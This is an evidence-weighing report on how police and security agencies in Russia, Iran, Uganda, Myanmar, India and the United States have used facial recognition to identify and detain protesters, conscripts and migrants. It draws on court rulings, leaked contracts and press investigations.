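The 29 people Masri interviewed were held for between ten minutes and 18 hours. Seven said police had told them the aim was to stop them from protesting, and at least 12 had to sign a promise not to protest or an acknowledgment of a warning before leaving. Others were treated much worse. Andrey Chernyshov, the bank employee with the "Peace to Ukraine" poster, said that in September officers kept him handcuffed overnight and used a stun gun on him when he asked them to loosen the cuffs.

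Police have occasionally confirmed the method in writing. In a letter published by OVD-Info, the police for Moscow's Tverskoy district told a detainee that officers had brought them in on 23 September 2022 because Sfera's data identified a "participant in public rally". In other cases, police admitted adding people to the wanted list because of earlier prosecutions for protesting or for "discrediting" the army. The Moscow City Court had described a narrower system, in which police use the city's video analysis to find wanted people, those under administrative supervision and those a court has banned from mass events. Someone previously fined for attending a rally would not fall into any of these groups unless police declared them wanted.

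By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help, asking Russian courts to declare the use of Sfera and the detentions unlawful. As of August 2023, the lower courts had refused in every case OVD-Info knew of.

### Sfera and Face Pay

Sfera does a different job from Face Pay, the metro's system for paying fares by face, though some accounts treat it as part of Face Pay. Face Pay users link a photograph to a bank card and a metro card, and at the gate the software only has to find them among the people who have signed up. Sfera checks everyone who passes, including those who pay with an ordinary ticket. Biometric Update's *Moscow metro biometric payment system hits 320000 users amid surveillance fears*, from May 2023, describes Sfera as a separate system, which the city's transport department operates.

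Police did not need Face Pay, which lets passengers pay by face at ticket gates, to identify people there. Face Pay opened in October 2021, according to *Surveillance of the population*, an overview by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Eight months earlier, on 2 February, police stopped Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, at Krylatskoye station because of a rally in January. According to their report, a "Face Control" system on a ticket gate had identified him.

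Sfera's starting date is less clear. According to the Strasbourg judgment, the Moscow metro had facial recognition cameras in spring 2018, and live recognition was tested in the city in 2019. Some accounts date Sfera's start to March 2019, while RFE/RL's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* (2026) dates facial recognition in the metro to autumn 2020. These dates are compatible if the metro ran trials before switching the system on everywhere.

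Face Pay is easy to confuse with the police system because both use VisionLabs technology and can identify a passenger at the gate. It is unclear whether police can search the photographs that Face Pay customers provide, but they would gain little from doing so because they already have passport photos.

### Where the figure of 595 comes from

OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) reports at least 595 known uses of facial recognition against dissenters, 141 of them preventive. The other 454 match the number of post-event detentions OVD-Info had recorded for 2021, so the total appears to combine post-event detentions from 2021 with preventive detentions from 2022. If so, it leaves out post-event detentions from 2022 and all cases from the first half of 2023.

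Like the 141, the total is a minimum for detentions. OVD-Info learns of cases mainly from people who ask it for help, and from court rulings and case files. People outside the big cities may be less likely to know about the group.

The figure of 454 detentions may not be a minimum for facial recognition, because police may have found some of these people by other means. When OVD-Info first published the figure, it attributed the increase in detentions to both facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks. It also noted that police were treating people who posted about a rally as its organisers, and police could identify some of them from the names on their posts. The evidence for facial recognition is stronger in the 141 preventive cases, because police stopped people in the metro within seconds or minutes of their passing a camera, and officers often named the system.

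### Glukhin v. Russia

*Glukhin v. Russia* concerns a protest in 2019, before police used post-event or preventive detention on a large scale. On 12 August that year, police arrested the activist Konstantin Kotov for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. Eleven days later, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov holding a banner that said he faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests.

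The metro's anti-extremism police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel the next day. By 26 August they had his name and address. On the morning of 30 August they went to his home, but he was out. About an hour later, officers arrested him at a metro station. He said they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless the protester uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court ruled that the cardboard figure of Kotov was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283. The appeal court held that the peaceful nature of his protest was irrelevant.

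Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights considered separately whether police had used it to identify him and to arrest him. The Telegram pictures did not include his name, yet police identified him within two days, and their report mentioned only unspecified "operational-search activities". When the judges asked the Russian government whether police had used the technology, it did not answer. The government defended the arrest as lawful by citing a decree that required the metro to have cameras that could detect "target persons". The court treated this as an implicit admission that police had used facial recognition in the arrest.

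The inference about how police identified Glukhin is the weaker of the two. An officer or an informant might have recognised him, and the OVD-Info report that the court cited in support mostly concerned protests in 2021. But the government knew how its police had found him and could easily have explained it. The government also told the court that he was not on any list of wanted persons, so if live cameras did identify him, somebody must have loaded his photograph into the system without declaring him wanted.

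On 4 July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's right to freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Glukhin had not blocked traffic, damaged property or hurt anyone. His only offence was failing to give notice of his protest, and the Russian courts had not explained why that justified arresting and convicting him.

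The court also found a violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private life. It accepted that Russian law gave police some basis for collecting the images, but had "strong doubts" about the quality of that law, which did not limit who could be targeted or for what kind of offence. The judges instead decided the case on whether using the technology on Glukhin was "necessary in a democratic society". They held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that data about someone's part in a peaceful protest deserves extra protection because it reveals a political opinion. Glukhin's offence, which involved a cardboard figure, was far too minor to meet that standard.

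The court declined to decide whether police may use facial recognition in general, and accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. A government could therefore argue that police may use it to find a violent suspect, but would have much more trouble defending a search for people who had merely attended a rally.

The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs, and the judgment became final on 4 October 2023. Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022 and left the Convention that September. It is still legally bound by judgments about events before then but refuses to comply with them. According to OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026), by February 2025 the court had awarded more than a billion roubles to people the group had defended over peaceful protests, and many of them had not received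 the money.

Russia's departure also limits future cases. The court can still rule on events before 16 September 2022, including at least 121 of that year's 141 preventive detentions. It has no jurisdiction over later events, including the stops after the mobilisation announcement.

### Protesters, conscripts and migrants since 2023

After the judgment, police continued to detain people who had attended events that were already over. Navalny died in prison in February 2024. According to the EUAA, police detained several mourners in the days after his funeral on 1 March, reportedly after identifying them from surveillance footage or online videos. By 9 December that year, OVD-Info had counted 1,199 arrests at public rallies, 672 of them at events in Navalny's memory.

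The number of arrests at rallies then fell sharply. OVD-Info counted 953 in 2023, 1,244 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 up to early December. These figures don't show how often police used facial recognition, and they would not include somebody stopped at a metro gate on the way to work. The fall could mean that police have become more lenient, that fewer people protest or that police now stop protesters before they get to a rally.

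Police have also used the metro cameras to find young men the army wants to conscript. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports that police stopped a 19-year-old in the metro in October 2025 and took him to a conscription centre, where about 20 other men were reportedly in the same position. Its source is the Civil Alliance of Russia, a rights group that was helping him. The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders* relies on the same group, so it does not independently confirm the account. "Evader" is also misleading, because he had formally appealed against his draft order and was preparing to challenge the response.

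In August 2026 the Interior Ministry announced that police had detained about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro with what it called the "newest technology". Blurred footage showed officers checking face matches in an app. According to RFE/RL, the ministry said the foreigners were on its register of people in breach of migration law and that the system also covered airports, railway stations and river ports. The ministry said it would repeat such operations regularly, including in other regions.

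These migrants were not dissidents, but police can use the same equipment to search for protesters on a list. The equipment is also spreading well beyond Moscow. According to VSquare, NtechLab's chief executive said in October 2023 that its system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021. Kyrgyzstan, where many Russians had gone to avoid the draft, joined the Russian system in spring 2023, so police there can now look for people on Russia's wanted list.

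## What facial recognition did Iran buy, and what is known of its use?

NtechLab, one of the four developers behind Moscow's cameras, also looked for customers abroad. In August 2019 it authorised the Iranian start-up Rasadco to install FindFace. Over the next three years the software reached a front company for the security services, a university and the city of Mashhad. The deals stayed secret until 3 March 2026, when Forbidden Stories, a group that continues the work of threatened or murdered journalists, published the "Eyes of Iran" investigation with Le Monde, Der Spiegel and other partners.

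The investigation is based on files leaked from Russian and Iranian companies. Alexander Abdelilah, one of its reporters, told France 24 that someone with inside knowledge of the system had helped check the files. That person is anonymous, so outsiders cannot question them. None of the companies and agencies involved replied to the reporters. Still, contracts with dates, prices and stamps are much better evidence than officials' boasts, which were most of what the public had before.

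### From a phone app to the Revolutionary Guards

NtechLab began in 2015. According to Biometric Update's *Iran's authorities using NtechLab's live facial recognition to crush dissent*, it became known in 2016 for a phone app, also called FindFace, that let people photograph a stranger and find that person on social media. Some users soon used it to harass Russian sex workers. The company later ranked among the most accurate in NIST's tests.

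In July 2022 Business Insider reported that NtechLab had more than 1,100 clients in over 60 countries, including large Western companies. The company, now under EU and US sanctions, claims 400 "major customers" in 34 countries. Its website does not list Iran.

Alexander Minin, then NtechLab's chief executive, signed the document that made Rasadco the company's partner. A larger company, Kama, later absorbed Rasadco. Abdelilah and Métézeau date the merger to 2021, but they also describe Kama granting a FindFace licence in November 2020. The Public's *Iran acquired facial recognition technology through a Russian company* dates the takeover to 2019, which fits the licence better. According to the investigation, the head of Kama belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, the armed force that led the crackdown on the recent protests.

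Kama's main known customer was the front company BPO, which describes itself as one of Iran's largest suppliers of electronic equipment. A BPO contract from August 2021 bears the stamps of both BPO and a second company, Samaneh Gostar Amin, with the same signature on each. Samaneh Gostar Amin held shares in a subsidiary of Zaeem, a technology company that served the Guards and the ministries of defence and intelligence.

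That long chain would be weak evidence on its own, because a company that works for a ministry can have other customers. An internal Kama document is much stronger evidence. Abdelilah and Métézeau report that it confirms that both the Guards and the Intelligence Ministry used the software, but they do not report what either agency used it for.

### What the contracts cover

| Buyer | Date | Price | Terms |
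|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | November 2020 | 4 billion rials (about €80,000) | Searches of recorded images and video among 100 million faces; no time limit |
| BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin | August 2021 | Nearly 9 billion rials (about €180,000) | Live identification on 200 cameras, with a database of 300 million "events"; no time limit |
| City of Mashhad | Between 2020 and 2022 | 3 billion rials (about €65,000) | Facial recognition software; no time limit |
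| Sharif University of Technology, Tehran | 2020 | Not published | Two contracts for "surveillance" |

The software records an "event" each time it detects a face. If each of the 200 cameras captured 10,000 faces a day, the system would record two million events daily and fill the database in 150 days. The second contract would therefore let the user look back over about five months of people's movements, as well as receive alerts.

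In a promotional document, NtechLab claimed that FindFace could find a face among 500 million in less than a second with "98% probability". The 2020 contract specifies a search of 100 million faces in less than three seconds, about a fifteenth of the advertised speed. Both figures could be true on different servers. Even at the slower speed, police could search photographs of Iran's entire population, about 90 million people, in under three seconds.

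The 98 per cent is harder to interpret, because it does not measure how often the software names the wrong person. If the software mistook one pair of strangers in a million for the same person, a search of 100 million faces would return about 100 strangers, and somebody would have to sort through them. UNITED24 Media's *Iran Deploys Russian-Made "FindFace" Software to Build Massive Domestic Surveillance State* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's summary of Le Monde's reporting, notes that the software struggles with video from low-quality cameras.

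### How cheap has identification become?

At the reporters' exchange rate, the 2021 contract cost about €900 per camera, or roughly 50 cents per camera per day over five years. The 2020 licence cost less than a tenth of a cent for each face it could search. If police used it only once, to name 1,000 people in footage of a single demonstration, they would have paid €80 per name.

The true price may have been even lower. The reporters' conversions assume about 50,000 rials to the euro, close to Iran's official rate at the time. A euro cost several times as many rials on the open market, so the first licence may have cost less than €20,000. Biometric Update, using a later rate, values the 2021 contract at about $68,000.

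These sums leave out the cameras, the servers and the wages of staff who check the matches. BPO was also a middleman, so the state may have paid BPO more than BPO paid Kama. The leaked Russian budget papers set aside more than 80 million roubles a year for NtechLab's software, or nearly €900,000 at the March 2026 exchange rate, so it is not always cheap. But even if the Iranian agencies paid ten times the contract price, a city police force could afford it. The licence is a small expense compared with the officers and vehicles needed to arrest people in a crowd.

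Nima Fatemi, the cybersecurity researcher who examined the files, says the software's retrospective search, called "offline mode", lets the authorities identify protesters without sending officers into the streets. The authorities already have millions of passport and driving-licence photographs to search.

### What "interaction tracking" adds

With "interaction tracking", agencies that have the Iranian version of FindFace can start from a face on a metro platform in Tehran or Mashhad and list dozens of people connected to that person. Ali, an Iranian with inside knowledge of the security industry who spoke under a pseudonym, described features that link people through their journeys and their contacts with one another. The system also handles number plates, so it can include car journeys.

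This weakens the protection that a mask gives. If a student covers her face at a march but travels there with a friend who does not, the software may fail to identify her. But if it recognises the friend and has often seen the two together on ordinary days, the police know whom to question. The friend may become a suspect too. If the police identified 1,000 protesters and the software listed 30 contacts for each, they would have up to 30,000 further names before removing duplicates, many of them belonging to people who had never been near a protest.

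It is unclear how well this works in practice. A map of relationships built from 200 cameras would have large gaps, and the best public evidence of the Iranian product at work is a promotional video from 2021, which shows crowds passing through the turnstiles of Panzdah-e Khordad metro station in Tehran. The software draws a green circle around each face and lists the person's estimated age, sex and emotion, and whether they have glasses, a beard or a surgical mask. The passengers show no sign of knowing about it. Ali said that Iranian-made products could not do this with moving faces in live video. The video shows that somebody ran FindFace on footage from a real station, but nobody has shown that the station kept the system after the demonstration.

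### Enforcing the dress rules

In the summer of 2022, Iranian officials announced that they would use facial recognition in public places, particularly to check what women were wearing. That September Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her hijab, and protests spread across the country. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that experts still disagree about whether the authorities used facial recognition against those protesters.

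The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which investigated abuses connected with the 2022 protests, described the growing use of technology against women in its March 2025 report. The authorities were flying drones to watch women in public places, and investigators believed that cameras on major roads were also being used to detect uncovered hair. The mission wrote that facial recognition software "was reportedly installed" at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran in April 2024. AccessWDUN, an American news site, presented the installation as a finding of the mission and said the software was meant to find women without a hijab. Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, called the surveillance "very far-reaching and highly intrusive" (Al-Monitor, 2025).

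Iran's government rejected the findings in its *Clarification Note*, calling them "an engineered arrangement of claims" written to fit conclusions the mission had already reached.

Much of the technology the mission described works without facial recognition. Approved users of Nazer, a police phone app, report cars in which they have seen an uncovered woman, giving the number plate, place and time. The system then sends a warning to the registered owner, who may be fined or lose the car. In September 2024 the police extended the app to allow reports of women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

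Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025) argues that Iran's surveillance system as a whole identifies people largely without facial recognition. During a 2025 campaign in Tehran, Mashhad, Shiraz and Isfahan, the authorities identified people from number plates, phones and civil records instead of their faces. They also used IMSI-catchers, which imitate a mobile phone mast to collect the identifying numbers of nearby phones. A national database called SHAHKAR links each SIM card to an identity number, so the police can get a name from a phone.

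The group, which researches Iranian surveillance, also notes that a program that recognises a woman's face cannot determine whether her scarf breaks the law. A person has to decide, or programmers have to write crude rules about what counts as covered hair. The 2023 Hijab and Chastity Law orders police to use cameras and artificial intelligence against women who break the dress rules, and requires businesses, banks and public bodies to give police their footage. Those clauses are good evidence of what officials wanted, but Holistic Resilience found little sign of facial recognition beyond small pilot projects and called the official claims exaggerated.

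Holistic Resilience published this in December 2025, three months before the leaked contracts became public. The contracts undermine its argument that advanced face-matching software was still out of Iran's reach. They are more consistent with its account of a patchy system, since the largest known contract covers 200 cameras, whereas Moscow had connected about 175,000 by 2020. But the cheaper 2020 licence may matter more to protesters than the live system, because searching recorded footage does not require a national network of live cameras.

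There is some sign that facial recognition has been used live in Mashhad. In December 2023, a journalist from Khorasan, a newspaper close to the government, posted a photograph of a control screen in the city's metro. He wrote that large screens showed everyone who passed the cameras, with their age and gender, and asked the municipality to explain. The city had bought facial recognition software, and the display resembles the one in the FindFace sales video. But the journalist did not name the product, and software can estimate someone's age without identifying them.

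### Chinese cameras

FindFace needs images, and many of Iran's cameras come from China. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2021 that Tiandy, a large Chinese camera maker, was selling video surveillance systems to Iran. Holistic Resilience lists Tiandy, Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview among the companies that have supplied Iranian military and intelligence bodies, often through several local representatives at once. It also says security agencies and city governments have kept importing such equipment through intermediaries despite sanctions on many of the makers.

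Holistic Resilience does not give quantities or contract terms for Tiandy, so there is much less evidence of what Tiandy's equipment does in Iran than for FindFace. Abdelilah and Métézeau do not say who made the 200 cameras in the 2021 contract.

### The protests of December 2025 and January 2026

Protests over the cost of living began at Tehran's Grand Bazaar in late December 2025 and peaked on 8 and 9 January, when security forces killed large numbers of people. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. By late January the rights group HRANA had counted 6,373 dead, including 214 members of the security forces, and was investigating nearly 20,000 more possible deaths, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Rounds Up Thousands in Mass Arrest Campaign After Crushing Unrest*. Abdelilah and Métézeau put the toll at more than 30,000, based on early estimates. HRANA's count is a minimum, and the higher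 figure may prove right but has not been established. In late February, Global Voices' *Iran's digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) still described the exact number as unknown.

Fatemi assumes that FindFace was running during the crackdown, which is reasonable because the authorities had the software and needed all their resources to suppress the protests. Protesters evidently feared something similar, since many covered their faces and some climbed poles to smash cameras. But none of the published contracts is later than 2022. Licences with no time limit allowed the buyers to keep using the software, but they do not establish that anyone had maintained it.

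The most direct claim that Iran used facial recognition is second-hand. My Privacy Blog, apparently relaying the New York Times, reports that interrogators confronted detainees with facial recognition matches, phone location data and screenshots of their social media posts. If the report is accurate, the authorities were using some face-matching program, though not necessarily FindFace. However, an interrogator might present an informer's tip as a computer match to protect the informer and frighten the detainee.

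HRANA had counted 42,486 arrests by late January. Software that can identify people from video would make so many arrests easier, but police can also arrest people on the spot or trace their phones. Even when police start from camera footage, they may not use face matching. During the 2022 protests, a bank's camera filmed a man called Mansur handing out leaflets. He told Forbidden Stories that security forces used the footage to trace his 13-year-old daughter, Hasti, and went to her school to arrest her. She was seriously injured as they pursued her and still has neurological damage. It is unclear from his account whether software or a person recognised anyone in the footage.

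### Since the war began

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, apparently with help from street cameras. The Insider's *Investigation finds Iran secretly acquired the Russian facial recognition system FindFace* cites a Financial Times report that Israeli intelligence had watched Tehran through its cameras for years, including one aimed at a car park near Khamenei's residence. The footage helped Israel learn his guards' working hours and routes. Abdelilah cautioned that access to camera feeds is separate from face-matching software, and said he did not know which program Israel had used. Forbidden Stories could not establish how much of Iran's own system survived the first attacks.

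Iran continued to search for protesters during the war. Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on more than 75 interviews, describes the fiercest repression in decades. Security forces dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed for taking part in the protests, and he later appeared blindfolded in a video confession. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest the mother of Zahra, a 23-year-old student in Turkey, over Zahra's public Instagram posts. The authorities did not need facial recognition to find her mother, because Zahra was posting in public.

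By November, at least 121 people arrested over the January protests had been sentenced to death, according to a rights group cited in *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026). On 8 November the judiciary announced the execution of three men over their alleged role in protests in Karaj, west of Tehran, and accused them of carrying out operations for Israel. No published evidence links a face match to any of these sentences. If Iranian courts do rely on such matches, a false match from blurred night footage of a crowd could lead to a wrongful execution.

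## Which other governments have used such systems on protesters?

Iran's security agencies got their face-matching software secretly, through a front company. Uganda's police announced what they had bought and what it cost, and said it would reduce violent crime. Police in India and Hong Kong also gave reasons that few people would object to, such as finding missing children or old people with dementia.

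Police may only identify a protester by name, or they may also list the person so that the name comes up at the next checkpoint or background check. Many of the people they identify are never detained. Officials tend to quote the number of people identified because it is the largest figure, while critics sometimes attribute every arrest to the cameras.

### Uganda

In 2019 Ugandan police confirmed that the government had paid at least $126 million for a network of Huawei street cameras with facial recognition. Quartz pointed out in *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, that this was more than the combined 2020 budgets of the ministries responsible for technology and science. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, reports that the Kampala project has 1,800 cameras, all linked to a national police command centre.

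South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei* reports that police expected the cameras to reduce violent crime. Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of what was then the largest opposition party, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", according to Kenya's The Standard. Police spokesman Fred Enanga denied that the force was using Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures, BusinessDay reported. The Standard also reported that Huawei's Safe City programme had reached more than 200 cities worldwide.

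In November 2020, less than two months before a presidential election, Ugandan security forces arrested the candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, a musician known as Bobi Wine. *Uganda 2020*, a survey of human rights in the country, reports that 54 people were killed in the protests that followed on 18 and 19 November. Police soon had more than 836 suspects in custody and confirmed that the Huawei cameras had helped them find some of the suspects. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the police confirmed using facial recognition and number-plate recognition as well as ordinary footage.

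A police admission is very good evidence that they used the system on protesters, but it does not show how many arrests depended on it. ugdailyeye's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020), a blog's copy of an Observer story, reports that police arrested more than 1,000 people after tracking them with Huawei's facial recognition. That is probably an exaggeration. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) describes security agencies reviewing the videos, sending out undercover officers and getting the first people they arrested to identify accomplices. Face matching may have produced a large share of the names or only a few.

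The authorities said they were looking for people who had burned tyres in the road, looted shops or undressed women wearing yellow, the colour of President Yoweri Museveni's party. Some of these are serious crimes that police anywhere would use video to solve. But rights groups told Quartz that the government had been using footage from the cameras to monitor opposition rallies since 2019, before the riots.

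A Huawei official who would not give his name told The Observer that the company's job was to supply the technology and that it had no part in the crackdown. Quartz's source said that Huawei staff were still in Uganda installing an integrated system at the time. Both accounts may be true, since installing a system is different from running searches on it, but a company with engineers on site during a crackdown would almost certainly know about it.

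Ugandan police have since acquired more surveillance technology with even less scrutiny. In October 2023 the deputy speaker of parliament transferred an inquiry into a number-plate tracking project to a classified committee, whose findings would go only to the president, the speaker and the security minister. State surveillance "continued to expand significantly" in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda* (2026).

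Many other African governments have bought similar systems. A study by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 of them had spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance technology, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Semafor describes the usual arrangement as a soft loan tied to cameras from Hikvision and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE, and gives the example of $250 million from a Chinese state bank. A government that borrows on those terms has little chance to look for a supplier with stricter conditions. Wairagala Wakabi, one of the study's editors, says in Global Issues' *AI* (2026) that the systems serve to monitor activists and track protesters, and that no independent evidence shows their effect on crime. The spending figures do not show how many protesters police have found this way, and the number may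 differ a lot between the 11 countries.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, began installing Huawei cameras that could match faces and number plates shortly before the army seized power in February 2021. The civilian government had presented them as a way to fight crime. The coup gave the army control of the cameras, and with them the means to search for protesters. But having the cameras is much weaker evidence of their use against protesters than the Ugandan police's admission of how they used theirs.

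Myanmar's police also had equipment for extracting data from phones, and the sale shows how little a seller can do once a government changes. The Swedish company MSAB confirmed that it had sold the police limited technology of this kind in 2019, under a civilian government, and told reporters that it had cancelled the licences after the coup. But Pulitzer Center's *Looking Back at the Camera* (2025) points out that, according to MSAB's own website, its products work with an expired licence. The Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a Myanmar group, believes security officers may have used Western tools of this kind on some of the thousands of people affected by the crackdown.

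### Delhi's police and Innefu Labs

Delhi's police bought two facial recognition systems in March 2018, one fixed and one portable, for about $120,000. Innefu Labs, an Indian company, made the software, and the Mumbai distributor Pelorus Technologies supplied it. The Indian news site The Wire cites tender documents in an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The documents, released under India's right-to-information law, list two purposes: matching missing people with unidentified people the police had found, and comparing photographs from investigations with files on known criminals.

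Within two years the police were using the software on crowds. In February 2020, after months of protests against a new citizenship law, violence broke out between Hindus and Muslims in north-east Delhi. Police collected 945 recordings from street cameras, phones and media companies and compared the faces in them with those in criminal files and other government databases. Officers told The Wire that they had also used the electoral roll, which holds a photograph of nearly every voter.

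Amit Shah, the home minister, told parliament that March that facial recognition had identified 1,922 perpetrators. Eleven months later the police commissioner credited the facial recognition system with 137 of the 1,818 arrests made so far, and driving-licence photographs and other information with another 94. On those figures, face matching led to less than 8 per cent of the arrests, or about one arrest for every 14 people the minister said it had identified. Some of the 1,922 may have been false matches, and the police may have identified others correctly but had no case against them.

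A riot is not a peaceful protest, and people suspected of murder or arson are not dissidents just because the violence had a political cause. The case matters here mainly because police took software bought to find missing people and used it to search an entire crowd for suspects, without a new law authorising this use.

Innefu's other products are more directly connected with protest. Its Innsight software analyses social media, and the company says it helps clients "identify key actors behind protests or riots". Innefu lists Delhi's police as a featured customer. During the protests over the citizenship law, the company produced an intelligence report that listed international figures "taking a negative stance on the bill". Criticising a bill is ordinary politics, so the report is good evidence that Innefu was willing to profile peaceful critics. It does not show that the police detained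 anyone it named.

Innefu's chief executive, Tarun Wig, declined to answer The Wire's questions, and the police did not reply. Shah told parliament that the police had not used data from Aadhaar, the national identity system, for facial recognition, and that privacy could not come before bringing rioters to justice. The head of Pelorus, Rahul Dwivedi, said that once police have a product, they are responsible for using it lawfully.

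### Herta's cameras on the railways

The Spanish company Herta Security sells to India on a much larger scale. A source at one of its Indian partners estimated that Herta's software runs on more than 4,000 cameras there (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, *Made in Spain*, 2026). The largest known project began in 2022, when a Delhi company won an €11.5 million contract for video surveillance at hundreds of stations in eastern India, with Herta supplying the face matching. By 2025, 540 facial recognition systems were working at 143 of the 392 planned stations. Herta's partners also say its software runs in three Delhi prison complexes and at the Ram temple in Ayodhya, and a company presentation lists 140 cameras in Ahmedabad.

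At least part of this growth is connected with the Nirbhaya Fund, which the Indian government set up in 2013 after six men raped and fatally injured a student on a Delhi bus. Campaigners had asked for legal aid and shelters. About half the money went to surveillance and policing, and 31 per cent to helplines and direct support for victims. Flavia Agnes, a Mumbai lawyer who estimates that she has worked on about 100,000 cases of violence against women, said she had not seen one in which such cameras helped identify the accused. She estimated that the victim knows the rapist in about 95 per cent of rapes. Reported crimes against women rose by about a third between 2014 and 2023, but this is weak evidence against the cameras because more women may be going to the police.

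One of Herta's partners said that the railway watchlist holds around a million people and that a match alerts armed police, who may stop the person. Passengers cannot find out who is on the list or why, and they have no way to contest a false match. If the software confused one pair of strangers in a million, a list that long would produce false matches for more than 60 per cent of innocent passengers. Either the railway uses a far stricter setting or an algorithm that copes with very long lists, or its officers ignore most of the alerts.

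Schmidt and colleagues document no case in which Herta's software picked out a protester, but their evidence shows what the police could do with it. Herta's founder, Javier Rodríguez Saeta, has spoken of using the company's main product at "demonstrations, sports races, religious gatherings and airports", although at a demonstration it could also be used to look for a bomber.

Herta confirmed that India uses its technology but would not discuss customers. It said it follows European data-protection principles in every market and cannot control how public authorities or integrators use its products. Yet four legal scholars told Schmidt and colleagues that the railway and Ahmedabad systems would be illegal in the European Union. The EU also paid for some of Herta's research, including €2.36 million for a project on analysing crowd behaviour. Herta says none of this money financed its work in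 India.

### India's student protests in 2026

In May 2026 the Indian authorities found that somebody had probably leaked the national medical entrance exam, and they voided the results of more than two million candidates. Around the same time, the chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. In response, a satirical movement named itself the Cockroach Janta Party, and in June tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a traditional protest site in Delhi, to demand the education minister's resignation.

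Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching*, describe police surveillance at the protests. Two police vehicles stood at the entrance, including a van called Ikshana with eight cameras and software that compared faces with police databases in real time. A surveillance tower recorded the site day and night, drones flew overhead, photographers hired by the police walked through the crowd, and at least one officer wore camera glasses. Both reporters covered the protests, so there is little doubt about the equipment. Connecting the van with either Innefu or Herta would be a guess.

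There is less evidence about what the matches led to. William Tharien, a 19-year-old who attended regularly, said he saw police detaining students at a metro station. He said officers recognised them from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. If he is right, covering one's face was not enough to avoid detention, and police were also identifying people by means other than matching faces to a passport database. Somebody had probably watched the footage and told officers at the station what to look for. Tharien's account supports the claim that police used video to detain protesters, but it is much weaker evidence that Ikshana identified them.

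Tharien also said the officers at metro stations made sure students saw them. Police usually hide when they want to catch people by surprise, so the officers may have meant to frighten students away from the protest.

### Minneapolis

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, had at least two facial recognition systems in Minneapolis in early 2026, according to current and former officials cited in Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*. One comes from Clearview AI, which collects face images from the internet. The other is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that uses technology from the Japanese company NEC and lets agents scan people's faces in the street.

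The government acquired both for other purposes. It developed Mobile Fortify for its border agency. In a 2024 report, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, described using Clearview to investigate child abuse. A $3.75 million contract the following year also covered investigations of attacks on law enforcement officers. Agents who regard a shouting crowd as a threat could apply that category to many protesters.

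ICE can combine the matches with other records. In April 2025 the data company Palantir won a contract worth nearly $30 million to build a system that identifies and tracks people for deportation. ICE also uses a Palantir database that joins government records with commercial data.

On 10 January 2026 Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old volunteer with a group that observes ICE, was driving behind an agent's car. The agent stopped, walked up to her and addressed her by name, although they had never met. He said that he had facial recognition and that his body camera was recording. Three days later she learned from an email, which gave no reason, that she had lost her membership of two government schemes that speed travellers through airports.

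The agent may have got her name from her number plate, since she was in a car, and mentioned facial recognition to unsettle her. The timing of the email suggests, but does not prove, that somebody had also put her name on a list. Another woman recorded an agent who photographed her at a peaceful protest and told her she was now in a "domestic terrorism" database. He wanted her to believe this, but his remark is poor evidence that the database exists. Local activists say that agents told at least seven citizens they were being recorded with facial recognition. Photographs and videos of agents scanning faces at protests support the more general claim that agents used the app there.

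In the best-documented match, FBI agents took still images from protest videos that members of the public had posted online and ran them through facial recognition. This produced a name, which later appeared in a federal criminal complaint about property damage. Because vandalism is a crime, the case provides little evidence of how the FBI treats peaceful protesters, but it shows that anyone who films a march and posts the video may be giving the police images they can use to identify people.

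Cleland and the woman the agent photographed were therefore identified, and possibly listed, without being detained. Biometric Update reports nothing like Moscow's preventive detentions. But losing travel privileges is still a penalty, and nobody had to justify it to a judge first.

A Department of Homeland Security spokeswoman called Mobile Fortify a lawful tool used nationwide. Clearview said its work for the department focuses on child exploitation and cybercrime, and Palantir said its work with ICE is meant to identify noncitizens. Cleland, an American citizen with no connection to child abuse or hacking, falls outside both companies' descriptions.

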